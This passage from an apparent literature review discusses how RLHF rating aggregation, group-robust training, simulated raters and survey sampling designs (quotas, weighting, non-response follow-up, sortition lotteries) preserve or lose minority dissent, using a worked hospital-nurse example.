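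Another experiment changed only the rule for combining toxicity ratings. These are the changes in toxicity compared with the untrained models:

| Rule | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater per response | −0.146 |
| Full consensus only | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives and that disagreement carries useful information.

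Averaging also reduces each response to one label and hides whether raters were divided, yet it did about as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting may therefore do worse mainly because it discards how strongly people objected. Another of the team's comparisons, which kept every rating, fits this explanation, as a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242 and a yes-or-no scale by only 0.198. Full consensus may have done poorly because dropping every response on which raters disagreed leaves little to train on.

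None of these gains concerns dissent within groups, because the first experiment measures differences between groups and the second pools everyone's ratings. Raters within each group disagreed a lot about toxicity, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44. The group models were trained on all of those ratings, but the published results are averages for each model, so they can't show whether the model trained on conservatives, for example, ever behaves as a minority of conservatives would like. Lower toxicity isn't evidence of that either, because the AI judge applied a single standard of toxicity to everyone. The researchers could have tested for dissent by comparing each model's answers with the ones that a minority of its own group preferred.

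### Protecting a group as a whole

Some training methods try to stop large groups from overwhelming small ones. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a separate reward model for each group. They then repeatedly find the group that the current chatbot serves worst and adjust the chatbot in that group's favor. In symbols, they look for the chatbot π that achieves

max over π of [ min over groups u of F_u(π) ]

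where F_u(π) is the average score that group *u*'s reward model gives the chatbot's answers, less the usual penalty for straying.

An ordinary single reward model predicted the second group's preferences correctly 70% of the time when the two groups were equal in size, but only 42% of the time when the first group was ten times larger. Chatbots trained with the single model on the lopsided data beat the starting model in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The MaxMin chatbot beat it in 57.5% by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's.

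Within each group, however, the method averages members' preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues define a group's preference as the share of its members who prefer one answer to another. If the chatbot releases results with probability *x*, the average share of nurses who get the behavior they want is 0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x, or 0.7 − 0.4x, which is highest when the chatbot never releases results. If nurses are the worst-served group, protecting them therefore means moving the chatbot further from what 30% of them want.

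The groups don't have to be occupations. The method includes an algorithm that assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrains the reward models, and repeats. The dissenting nurses could end up in a group with like-minded doctors, and the method would protect them. But a developer has to choose the number of groups in advance, and if people hold more positions than there are groups, some would have to share a reward model with people who disagree with them. The method would also equally protect a group of people who want the chatbot to be curt with patients addicted to drugs.

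In the larger of their experiments, GPT-4 simulated the raters, following a written preference for each group, and the algorithm sorted two groups correctly within a few rounds. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) likewise tests its method on 60 simulated raters in three groups, with 80% to 85% consistency within each group. Experiments like these can show that a method distinguishes groups, but not how it would treat a lasting minority within a group, because the researchers didn't include one in any group.

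*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to protect groups when someone is choosing among finished models. It calculates a margin for each pair of models, which is wins minus losses divided by the number of comparisons. A *maximal lottery* uses these margins to give each model a probability of selection such that no single rival beats the draw on average. On data from LMArena, a public site where people compare models, the lottery put nearly all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse with users writing in some languages. The paper's *robust lottery* maximizes the worst result over different mixtures of groups. It spread its weight over several models, which raised the win rate for the worst-served groups and modestly lowered it for the best-served ones. It had a similar effect when applied to HUMAINE's ethnic groups.

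A lottery, too, represents each group only by its margins. With the chatbot's two possible behaviors as the options, the nurses' margin for holding results back is (70 − 30)/100, or 0.4. If every other group also leans toward holding back, even slightly, the robust lottery gives that option a probability of 100%, however large the minorities within the groups are. If doctors instead favor releasing results by 80 to 20, their margin is −0.6, and the robust lottery holds results back 40% of the time. This helps the dissenting nurses, but only because most doctors agree with them.

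### Modeling the people inside a group

Another approach is to predict what different members of a group would say. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) introduces DEM-MoE, a model that predicts how a particular person will rate a text. It combines the text with a learned profile of the rater and their demographic traits. A gate passes the combination to two or three of several small subnetworks, called experts. On a dataset of about 108,000 comments rated for toxicity, DEM-MoE predicted ratings more accurately than every competing model for every demographic group. It did worse on the DICES dataset, where demographic traits do little to predict how people rate.

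The paper reports that experts specialize "within groups", meaning that they capture differences between, for example, Black and Asian raters within the category of race. In this reference, those count as differences between groups. DEM-MoE can still represent an individual dissenter through her profile if she has rated other texts. In four of the five datasets, at least 85% of the raters appeared in both training and testing, so those results mostly concern people the model had already learned about.

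The accuracy measure also favors majorities when the model has no information about a person. Xu and colleagues use the average distance between predicted and actual ratings. If no is 0 and yes is 1, predicting 0 for every nurse gives an average error of 0.30. Predicting 0.3, the true share of yes answers, gives 0.42, so a model that ignores the minority scores better than one that gets the split exactly right.

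*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses variation within groups most directly. Its method estimates how a country's population would answer a survey question without using any survey answers. It always sorts people by age and gender, and a language model adds other traits that matter for the question, such as religion or education. The method then forms groups from public statistics, and a language model writes several different perspectives for each group. A model predicts a distribution of answers from each perspective, and the method averages these distributions within each group and then across groups.

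The researchers compared the estimates with real survey results for 2,088 questions, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Across four language models and two sets of questions, the distance was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that produces one distribution for each broad community.

That comparison is for whole countries, where errors in different groups can cancel out. A further test, on demographic subgroups, is more relevant to dissent. Wu and colleagues used individual answers from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey and the World Values Survey to work out how people in each subgroup had answered, which they could do for 79% of the groups. The average distance from the real subgroup distributions was 0.381 with one perspective per group and 0.267 with several, a 30% reduction.

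This is the best evidence here that modeling variation inside groups improves accuracy about those groups. But the remaining error is large, since a distance of 0.267 on a yes-or-no question is roughly the difference between a 70–30 split and a 95–5 split.

The method has no data on how common each perspective is, so it weights them equally within a group. If a language model writes four perspectives from nurses who would withhold results and one from a nurse who would release them, the method will estimate roughly 20% dissent, whatever the real share is.

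Wu and colleagues compared weighting the groups equally with weighting them by population. Equal weights did best overall, though often by little. With one model, the distance was 0.267 with equal weights and 0.275 with population weights. This is surprising, since the target is the opinion of the whole population. But estimates tended to be less accurate for groups with larger weights, so population weighting magnified the worst errors. The population weights are also approximate, because the method multiplies separate national figures as if age, religion and education were unrelated. The result does not justify weighting real survey answers equally when the goal is to estimate a population's opinion, and Wu and colleagues say equal weighting is not a universal rule of fairness.

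### Can simulated nurses replace missing ones?

If dissenting nurses don't answer surveys or join rater pools, a developer might use a language model to simulate them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared four language models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The models tended to misportray groups and to flatten them, making their members seem more alike than they are. Wang and colleagues also warn that prompting a model with an identity can essentialize that identity, the same danger Mansbridge saw in descriptive representation. Flattening is a particular problem here because the developer is using the simulation to recover variation within the group.

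The DEM-MoE paper also tested simulated raters. It gave four language models a demographic persona and asked them for ratings on the five datasets. The baseline was to predict each dataset's average rating every time.

| Dataset | Average error of the best language model | Average error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 0.488 | 0.829 |
| Toxicity | 0.927 | 1.045 |
| Offensiveness | 0.778 | 0.815 |
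| Politeness | 0.933 | 0.846 |
| Doctors' communication with patients | 0.989 | 0.873 |

The paper describes the simulated ratings as moderately aligned with people's ratings. But all four models did worse than the baseline on the last two datasets, and the medical one is the closest to the nurses' question.

Adding simulated ratings to DEM-MoE's training data helped on offensiveness and safety but not on the medical conversations. One strategy deliberately created disagreement by drawing half of the simulated raters from people with very different profiles and rating habits. It generally helped less than adding simulated raters at random and did worst of all on the medical data. The authors recommend using such ratings sparingly on personal subjects and "never as substitutes for real, diverse human judgments".

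These experiments used models that are now well behind the best. Newer ones may imitate people more accurately, but a stronger model won't necessarily fix the problem. More variety is an improvement only if it matches the variety among real people. When Wu and colleagues used a larger model to write the perspectives, they became more varied, but the average distance on health and environment questions rose from 0.255 to 0.310.

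Simulating missing dissenters can't provide evidence of how many there are. To check a simulated figure of 30%, a developer would have to ask nurses, including those who usually don't answer, and would then no longer need the simulation. Simulation can still help developers choose which answers to show raters. For example, a language model can draft the case for releasing results, and real nurses can say whether they agree with it.

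### Matching opinion, presenting it and choosing a default

Some disputes about these methods arise because researchers have different aims, each of which needs its own test. A developer might want a model that predicts what nurses think, a chatbot that explains the controversy, or a chatbot that behaves acceptably when a patient asks for a result.

If the model is meant to predict nurses' answers, the share it gives each answer should match the share among real nurses. The test is to compare its distribution with answers from nurses it has not trained on, separately for each profession and preferably for each workplace. Demographic Pluralism comes closest to this test with its subgroup comparison. Matching hospital staff overall would not be enough, and neither would guessing each nurse's vote with high accuracy, which a model can do by always guessing no. Passing the test also would not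 show how a chatbot should act.

A chatbot can also present several views in one answer. If a hospital manager asks what nurses think about releasing results, a good answer gives both positions, the reasons for each, and roughly what share of nurses hold it. A developer should test the answer by asking nurses on each side whether it states their view fairly. Giving different users different answers doesn't achieve the same thing, because each user may still read only one side.

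AI judges may be unreliable for this test. Zhang and colleagues found that one judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed, about as often as when they agreed. On ambiguous requests, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations but only 6.9 to responses that asked the user what they meant, although asking is equally reasonable.

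When the chatbot has to act, most defaults will disappoint somebody. Chua and colleagues note that even methods designed for diversity can collapse several acceptable answers into one target. A developer should therefore measure how many people in each group can accept the default, how much it burdens those who can't, and whether a user can change it, rather than whether the chatbot's answers match the share of the group holding each view.

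*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) suggests dividing rating work into separate dimensions, each with its own procedure, though it leaves open how to weigh the dimensions when they conflict. For the hospital chatbot, clinical reviewers could treat nurses' knowledge of what patients misunderstand as evidence and check it, while a vote that includes patients could decide whether patients should wait for results or know them right away. The developer could also ask all 100 nurses about a default that holds results back unless the patient asks for them. If all 70 nurses in the majority and 25 of the other 30 accept this default, it has far more support than the original vote suggested, and the developer knows that five nurses still object.

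## Sampling and weighting designs compared

A developer that wants to keep the nurses' 70–30 split in its data can invite more nurses, reserve places for particular kinds of nurse, weight the answers, or follow up with nurses who didn't reply. Survey researchers and organizers of citizens' assemblies developed most of these methods, and there are few trials with AI raters. But simple calculations can show how each design would affect the 30%.

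### How many nurses are enough

If a share *q* of nurses hold a view and a developer picks *n* nurses at random, the chance that at least one of them holds it is

1 − (1 − q)^n

A random sample of nine nurses has a 96% chance of including at least one who holds a view shared by 30% of nurses. Reaching a 95% chance takes 29 nurses for a view held by 10%, and 99 for a view held by 3%. OpenAI's GDPval had at least five people per occupation. Five nurses chosen at random would miss a 30% minority about one time in six and a 10% minority more than half the time.

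A lone dissenter may keep quiet, which is one of Mansbridge's reasons for wanting several. For a 95% chance of including at least two dissenters, a panel needs 14 members if 30% of the group hold the dissenting view and 46 if 10% do. The panel must be larger if dissenters are less willing to take part. For example, if 10% of nurses hold a view and they accept invitations half as often as their colleagues, they make up only 5.3% of those who accept. The panel then needs 56 members instead of 29 for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

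A panel's unanimity is weak evidence that the whole profession agrees. If 26% of nurses dissented, a random panel of ten would still be unanimous about one time in 20.

Estimating the size of a minority takes more people than finding it. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 40 nurses and a 30% share, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the true figure could easily be 16% or 44%. Halving the margin takes 160 nurses. If the developer splits the 40 into 20 ward nurses and 20 home-care nurses and wants a figure for each, the margins grow to about 20 points. A developer can learn most of the objections it needs to hear from a few dozen nurses, but it needs a few hundred to say how many nurses share them.

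### Copying answers from under-represented raters

Rater pools are rarely random samples, so a developer may have to correct the mix of people afterward. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, adapt post-stratification weighting to training data. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication, sorts raters into groups and gives everyone in group *s* the weight

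w_s = P_s / S_s

where P_s is the group's share of the population and S_s is its share of the rater pool. The developer multiplies all the weights by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers and copies each answer until it appears that many times.

To test PAIR, the researchers used the 3,000 tweets from the screen-layout experiment by Kern and colleagues. They drew 12 real ratings of each tweet to estimate how likely people were to call it offensive. Then they simulated a population split equally between two types of rater. Type A raters were less likely than the real raters to call a tweet offensive, by a fixed amount between 5 and 30 percentage points, and type B raters were more likely by the same amount.

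| Training data | Type A ratings per tweet | Type B ratings per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, same size as representative | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

In the smaller unbalanced set, type A supplies two-thirds of the ratings but makes up half the population, so its weight is 0.75 and type B's is 1.5. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, which is why each type B rating appears twice in the adjusted data.

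The researchers trained a language model on each dataset and measured its calibration as the average gap between the probability it gave and the actual share of raters who had called a tweet offensive. The gap widened with unbalanced data as the two types of rater differed more, but with PAIR it stayed close to the gap for representative data. Accuracy on yes-or-no predictions hardly differed between the datasets.

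Calibration is the better measure for dissent, because a measure that checks only the majority answer would miss the error if the yes share among nurses were estimated at 18% when it was 30%.

PAIR did not help when the task was to detect hate speech, which raters had marked in only 16.7% of cases. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the label's rarity combined with how they built the simulation. Among tweets on which 40% to 60% of raters had said yes, PAIR showed signs of improving calibration for hate speech too. They simulated each dataset only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

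The copies also make the data look more informative than they are. A weighted sample has an *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted respondents that would give the same precision. Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024), in *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*, calculate it with an approximation from the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

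For the PAIR data this is 12² / (6 × 1² + 3 × 2²) = 144 / 18 = 8. The developer has 12 rows per tweet, but they come from nine raters and give about as much precision as eight raters counted once each. A margin of error calculated as if 12 people had answered would be about 18% too narrow.

Copying can only repeat the answers of group members who responded. Suppose three home-care nurses join a pool, and half of all home-care nurses would release test results. One time in eight, all three will say no, and PAIR will copy their answers to make six noes. The simulation couldn't reveal such a lasting bias because all its type B raters had the same tendencies, so any three could represent the rest. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that these shared tendencies are a strong assumption.

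### Quotas, strata and what they assume

A quota sets the mix of participants before anyone answers. For a panel of 40, a developer might require 20 ward nurses and 20 home-care nurses, and also 20 junior and 20 senior nurses. But 20 junior ward nurses and 20 senior home-care nurses would meet both quotas with no senior ward nurses or junior home-care nurses.

Quotas on combined traits would prevent this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four workplaces, three levels of experience, two shifts and five regions make 120 combinations, three times the number of seats. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2024) describes this problem for citizens' assemblies. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) points out that organizers also often don't know how common a complicated combination is in the population.

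Sampling separately from each workplace (stratifying by workplace) also reduces chance error a little. If 10% of ward nurses and 50% of home-care nurses would say yes, taking 20 from each reduces the margin of error on the overall share from about 14 points to 13.

Ebadian and Micha propose guaranteeing any group of people, whether or not it matches a predefined category, a share of the seats equal to its share of the population. For example, any 30% of nurses would be entitled to three seats on a ten-seat panel of nurses. A panel meets this standard if no group could use its share of seats to choose representatives who are closer to every one of its members than the panel is. They prove that a lottery can give everyone an equal chance of selection while always staying within a constant factor of the standard.

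The guarantee depends on how the developer measures closeness, and Ebadian and Micha suggest building the measure from traits such as age and education. Two nurses who matched on those traits would count as perfect representatives of each other even if they disagreed about test results. Ebadian and Micha's main results also assume that organizers can select people from the population whether or not they volunteer.

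#### Sorting volunteers by opinion

A developer can instead ask all volunteers about test results and then fill 28 of the 40 places from those who say no and 12 from those who say yes. This fixes the number of dissenters who attend, but the developer has to know that 12 is the right number. If it relies on replies in which 18% said yes, it will choose seven dissenters and repeat the bias, so it needs a figure from another source, such as a union ballot.

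Volunteers with the rarer opinion may also be hard to find. Climate Assembly UK, a panel of 110 people in 2020, asked volunteers how concerned they were about climate change. A proportional share for people who were "not at all concerned" would have been 6.5 seats, but only 4 of the 1,715 volunteers gave that answer. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the organizers should have invited many more people than the roughly 60,000 they did. Because they asked about opinion, the organizers could at least see the shortage, which they might have missed with quotas only on age and region.

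A developer can verify that a nurse works in home care but not what her opinion is, and a volunteer who wants a seat may claim whichever view is in short supply. Misreporting is a problem for assembly lotteries in general. De Azevedo and Gölz cite research showing that under two existing selection methods, people who misreport their traits can raise their chance of selection from almost nothing to near certainty when the pool is large. Asking volunteers for their opinion before telling them that it affects selection would reduce the incentive to misreport it.

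#### Oversampling known dissenters

A proportional panel of 40 nurses has only 12 dissenters if 30% of nurses dissent, and only four if 10% do. If the developer wants to understand the dissenters' reasons, it can invite 20 nurses from each side. To calculate any figure for nurses as a whole, it then gives each dissenter in the 30% case a weight of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and each of the others a weight of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. This reduces the effective sample size from 40 to about 34, a modest loss. For a 10% minority, the weights are 0.2 and 1.8, and the effective sample size falls to about 24.

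The weights have to stay with the data. If a team trains a reward model on the 20–20 panel without applying them, the two answers get equal scores, as if the profession were evenly divided.

Oversampling is riskier for very rare views because mistaken answers can outnumber sincere ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 nurses want the chatbot to be curt with patients addicted to drugs, and 3% of the others pick that answer by accident. About 40 nurses will then appear to hold the view, but 30 of them don't. A developer that recruited from this list would mostly get people who don't hold the view. If it asked all 40 again before recruiting, only about one of the 30 would repeat the mistake. With a 30% minority, the same error rate would add only 21 false dissenters to 300 real ones.

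#### Estimating small cells with a model

*Multilevel regression with post-stratification* estimates opinion in cells that have few replies. An analyst fits a model that predicts answers from traits such as workplace, experience and region. The analyst then multiplies the estimate for each cell by the number of nurses in it and adds up the results. Within the model, a cell's estimate is a compromise between its own replies and what similar cells suggest. In a simplified version,

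estimate = (n/σ² × cell's own share + 1/τ² × predicted share) / (n/σ² + 1/τ²)

Here *n* is the number of replies in the cell, σ² is the variance of individual answers and τ² is the variance of the true cell shares around the model's predictions. Suppose three of four rural night nurses say yes, the model predicts 30% for nurses like them, σ² is 0.21 and τ² is 0.01. The estimate is 37%, but with 100 replies and the same 75% yes share, it would be 67%.

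This keeps an analyst from reading too much into four answers. But if 75% of rural night nurses do favor releasing results, the model will greatly understate their support until many more of them reply. The method assumes that people with similar traits hold broadly similar views, so it is least reliable for a small group whose views differ from those of similar groups.

#### The same nurses under each design

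The next table uses the two earlier survey examples, in which the true yes share is 30%. In one, ward nurses reply twice as often as home-care nurses. In the other, nurses who would say no reply twice as often as those who would say yes. The rows that include experience assume equal numbers of junior and senior nurses in each workplace. Among ward nurses, 0% of juniors and 20% of seniors would say yes, and among home-care nurses, 30% of juniors and 70% of seniors would.

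| Design | What it assumes about nurses in the same cell | Yes share if workplace affects who replies | Yes share if opinion affects who replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | All nurses are one cell, and those who reply think like the rest | 23% | 18% |
| Quotas, strata or PAIR by workplace | Within a workplace, those who reply think like the rest | 30% | 19% |
| Quotas by workplace and experience | The same within each combination | 30% | 21% |
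| Multilevel regression by workplace and experience | The same, and similar cells hold similar views | About 30% | About 21% |
| Opinion strata or oversampling, with the yes share taken from the replies | Those who reply with a given opinion are like others who hold it | 23% | 18% |
| Opinion strata or oversampling, with the correct yes share from elsewhere | The same | 30% | 30% |

When opinion affects who replies, finer categories help only to the extent that they separate the two camps. The last row is correct only because the developer already knew the answer. Stratifying by opinion is more useful for further questions, such as whether the dissenters would accept a chatbot that releases only normal results.

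### Going back to the nurses who did not answer

A developer that doesn't know the true share can try to learn it from the nurses who didn't reply. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a way to do this in 1946, for surveys that began by mail. *Non-response follow-up for business surveys* (Neusy, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes their method. The surveyor interviews a random sample of the people who haven't replied and weights their answers to represent everyone else who didn't reply.

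Of the 1,000 nurses, 340 replied and 60 of those said yes, or about 18%. Among the 660 who didn't reply, 240 would say yes, or about 36%. The developer picks 66 of the 660 at random and reaches all of them. It should expect about 24 yeses and gives each answer a weight of 10:

(60 + 10 × 24) / 1,000 = 30%

The estimate has a margin of error of about 7 points. A pollster would calculate a narrower margin of roughly 4 points from the 340 replies alone, but the estimate from those replies is off by 12 points.

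The interviews are the main expense. If an interview costs $200 and an online reply costs $10, the 66 interviews would cost $13,200, which would buy 1,320 more online replies from a larger group of nurses. But if the same kinds of nurses replied, the estimate would still be 18%.

Smith (2006), in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*, notes that following up only a sample of nonrespondents lets an organization concentrate its resources on fewer people. In simulations with real business data, Neusy and colleagues found that a fixed budget produced the best results when the follow-up sample was small enough for interviewers to keep calling until each case was settled. With a larger sample, the money ran out while many cases were still open. The researchers expect most of their conclusions to apply also to surveys of people.

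Statistics Canada has tried a version of this in its Canadian Social Survey. Mather and colleagues report that it telephoned a random 75% of nonrespondents in one round and 50% in another, while still sending everyone reminders by mail, email and text. In their simulations, telephoning a smaller share did not noticeably increase bias as long as the analysts used suitable weights. But if the survey answers depended on something the analysts never observed, such as how busy people were, some bias remained even when everyone was eligible for a call. Unrecorded distrust of chatbots could bias a survey of nurses in the same way.

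#### When the follow-up meets refusals

Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that everyone in the follow-up sample would answer, which Neusy and colleagues call unrealistic today. Suppose that 12 of the 24 nurses in the follow-up who would say yes refuse to answer, as do 14 of the 42 who would say no. The developer then has 40 answers, 30% of them yes. The usual adjustment increases the weights of those 40 to cover the 26 who refused, which assumes that the nurses who refused think like those who answered. The combined estimate is then about 26%, which is closer to the truth than 18% but still too low.

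The developer can also report limits that don't depend on that assumption. The overall yes share would be 18% if all 26 would have said no, and 44% if all 26 would have said yes. Before the follow-up, the possible range was 6% to 72%. These limits ignore chance error in drawing the 66 names, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, want pollsters to publish a figure that reflects this kind of uncertainty. When nothing is known about the people who didn't respond, their total margin of error is

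½ × √(r²/N + (1 − r)²)

where *r* is the response rate and *N* is the number of respondents. For the first 340 nurses it is 33 points. For a New York Times/Siena poll in mid-2024 with a response rate of about 1.4%, it would be about 49 points, whereas the published margin of sampling error was 2.8.

Election polls usually come much closer than a 49-point margin suggests, so Dominitz and Manski also allow for partial knowledge. If the developer has good reason to think that between 20% and 60% of the nurses who still haven't answered would say yes, the range after the follow-up narrows to between 23% and 34%. Readers who find that assumption too generous can use the wider range.

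### Lotteries for citizens' assemblies

Organizers of citizens' assemblies face a similar problem. They invite thousands of people at random, but only a few percent volunteer, and the volunteers differ from the population. From these volunteers, the organizers draw a panel that meets quotas on traits such as age and education. A developer could recruit nurses in the same way instead of asking head nurses for names.

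Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) found in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* that an earlier selection program gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat. In one assembly with 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, the average chance was 6.4%, but at least one volunteer had a chance of 0.03% or less. Their replacement, LEXIMIN, keeps the quotas and makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It raised the lowest chance in that assembly to 2.6%. Across ten assemblies, the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was between 26% and 65% of what a perfectly equal lottery would give.

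LEXIMIN protects individual volunteers but doesn't guarantee seats to a subgroup that has no quota. Suppose 12 dissenting nurses volunteer and each has at least a 5% chance of selection, so that they hold at least 0.6 seats on average. If the lottery picked them independently, at least one would be chosen 46% of the time. But if the program put all 12 on the same few possible panels, that figure could be as low as 5%. In the one assembly where Flanigan and colleagues checked groups defined by a few combined traits, LEXIMIN represented them about as accurately as the old program.

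This clustering can happen because LEXIMIN builds a small set of possible panels and draws one of them. De Azevedo and Gölz choose at random from all panels that meet the quotas. They compared the methods on data from real assembly lotteries by removing the quotas for one trait, such as age, and checking how often the panels met them anyway. For many traits, the chance under LEXIMIN was exactly zero, while their method was more likely to meet the missing quotas. But their method can give individual volunteers a lower chance of selection. Across 47 assemblies, the lowest chance any volunteer had averaged 3.4%, compared with 8% under LEXIMIN. A second version aims for LEXIMIN's individual chances while spreading the draw over many more panels, and it was also more likely than LEXIMIN to meet the missing quotas.

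The earlier method by Flanigan and colleagues comes closest to a guarantee for subgroups. It estimates how likely each kind of person is to volunteer and gives the least likely a greater chance of selection in the final draw. Under certain conditions, every group in the population then gets nearly its proportional number of seats on average, including groups nobody specified. But the estimates are based on recorded traits, so dissenting nurses who volunteer less often than otherwise similar colleagues will still get too few seats.

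### Publishing the split

A developer that has measured dissent well can still hide it by reporting only that "nurses say no". For each group, it should publish how many people it invited, how many answered and how many chose each answer, with a margin of error. A press release could include, for example, "We invited 1,000 nurses and 340 answered. Of those, 280 said no and 60 said yes. After following up a sample of those who didn't answer, we estimate that between 18% and 44% of all the nurses would say yes, before allowing for sampling error."

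Numbers don't show why people disagree, so the developer can also let dissenters write a *minority statement*, a short account of their position that the majority can't edit. The statement should include how many people support it and how they were recruited. If three nurses on a random panel of 40 sign one, the share of all nurses who agree could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, and the statement should include that range. If the developer has oversampled dissenters, the number of signatures doesn't measure how common the view is, so the statement should give the weighted share instead.

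Minority statements can make fringe views look more important than they are, especially if reporters quote the most striking one. Requiring a minimum number of supporters would help, but a high threshold would leave out small groups with a good argument. A reasonable compromise is to print a full statement for any view that a fixed share of the group supports, perhaps 10%, and to summarize each of the others in one sentence that gives its number of supporters. The developer should choose the threshold before it sees the answers, so that it can't set the threshold to exclude a view it finds inconvenient.

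#### Small groups and privacy

Detailed results can identify people. If a report shows that one of two male night nurses in a small town said yes, the other man knows who it was. Statistical agencies often withhold figures for table cells below a minimum size to prevent this. Such a rule can hide dissent if the minimum applies to the number of people who gave an answer instead of the size of the group. If a developer hides any answer given by fewer than ten people, and 30 home-care nurses split 21 to 9, the report would show only the majority's answer.

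Applying the minimum to the size of the group works better. For example, the developer could combine small workplaces until each category has at least 30 nurses, then publish every answer within each category. The developer also has to check that readers can't recover a hidden figure by subtraction. If the report gives 12 yeses overall and 9 in home care, readers can work out the ward figure even if it is hidden. If everyone in a category gives the same answer, publishing the result reveals what each member said, however large the category is.

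Eckman and colleagues warn that releasing weights derived from raters' characteristics may raise confidentiality concerns. If only one rater in a file has a weight of 7.3, anyone who knows how the developer calculated the weights may be able to identify that rater. Giving qualified researchers access under an agreement would allow outside checks without publishing the file.

### What each design can protect

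Better sampling doesn't change the rule that combines the answers. A reward model would score the two answers 1.54 apart with the 340 raw replies and 0.85 apart with the correct 30% share. A majority vote returns "no" in both cases. The table compares the designs at the four points where dissent can be lost.

| Design | Recruitment | Replies | Aggregation | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger random sample | Misses fewer minorities by chance | No protection | No protection | Narrower margins, which can mislead if replies are biased |
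| Quotas on single traits | Includes each category, but not each combination | Corrects differences between categories only | No protection | Allows figures by category if enough people answer |
| Quotas on combined traits | Includes chosen combinations until seats run out | Corrects somewhat more | No protection | Cells may be too small to publish |
| Strata by workplace role | Includes each role | Corrects differences between roles only | No protection | Allows figures by role |
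| Strata by opinion | Includes dissenters if enough volunteer | Corrects the split only with a reliable outside figure | No protection | Shows when one side is missing |
| Oversampling with weights | Includes enough dissenters to study | Needs a reliable outside figure | Preserves the share if the weights stay attached | Gives a fuller account of dissenters' reasons |
| PAIR | Can't add people who never joined | Corrects differences between groups only | Changes scores, but rarely a majority vote | Copies can make the sample look too large |
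| Multilevel regression with post-stratification | Can't add people who never joined | Corrects differences between modeled cells only | No protection | Gives estimates for small cells, but can understate unusual ones |
| Follow-up sample | Reaches only people on the original list | Strongest correction, limited by refusals | No protection | Supports a range for the true share |
| Assembly lottery | Avoids hand-picking and gives volunteers a fairer chance | Can't correct for dissenters who don't volunteer | No protection | Makes selection easier to check |
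| Full distributions and minority statements | No protection | Reveals how many people didn't answer | Keeps the split on record beside the single result | Strongest protection, subject to privacy |
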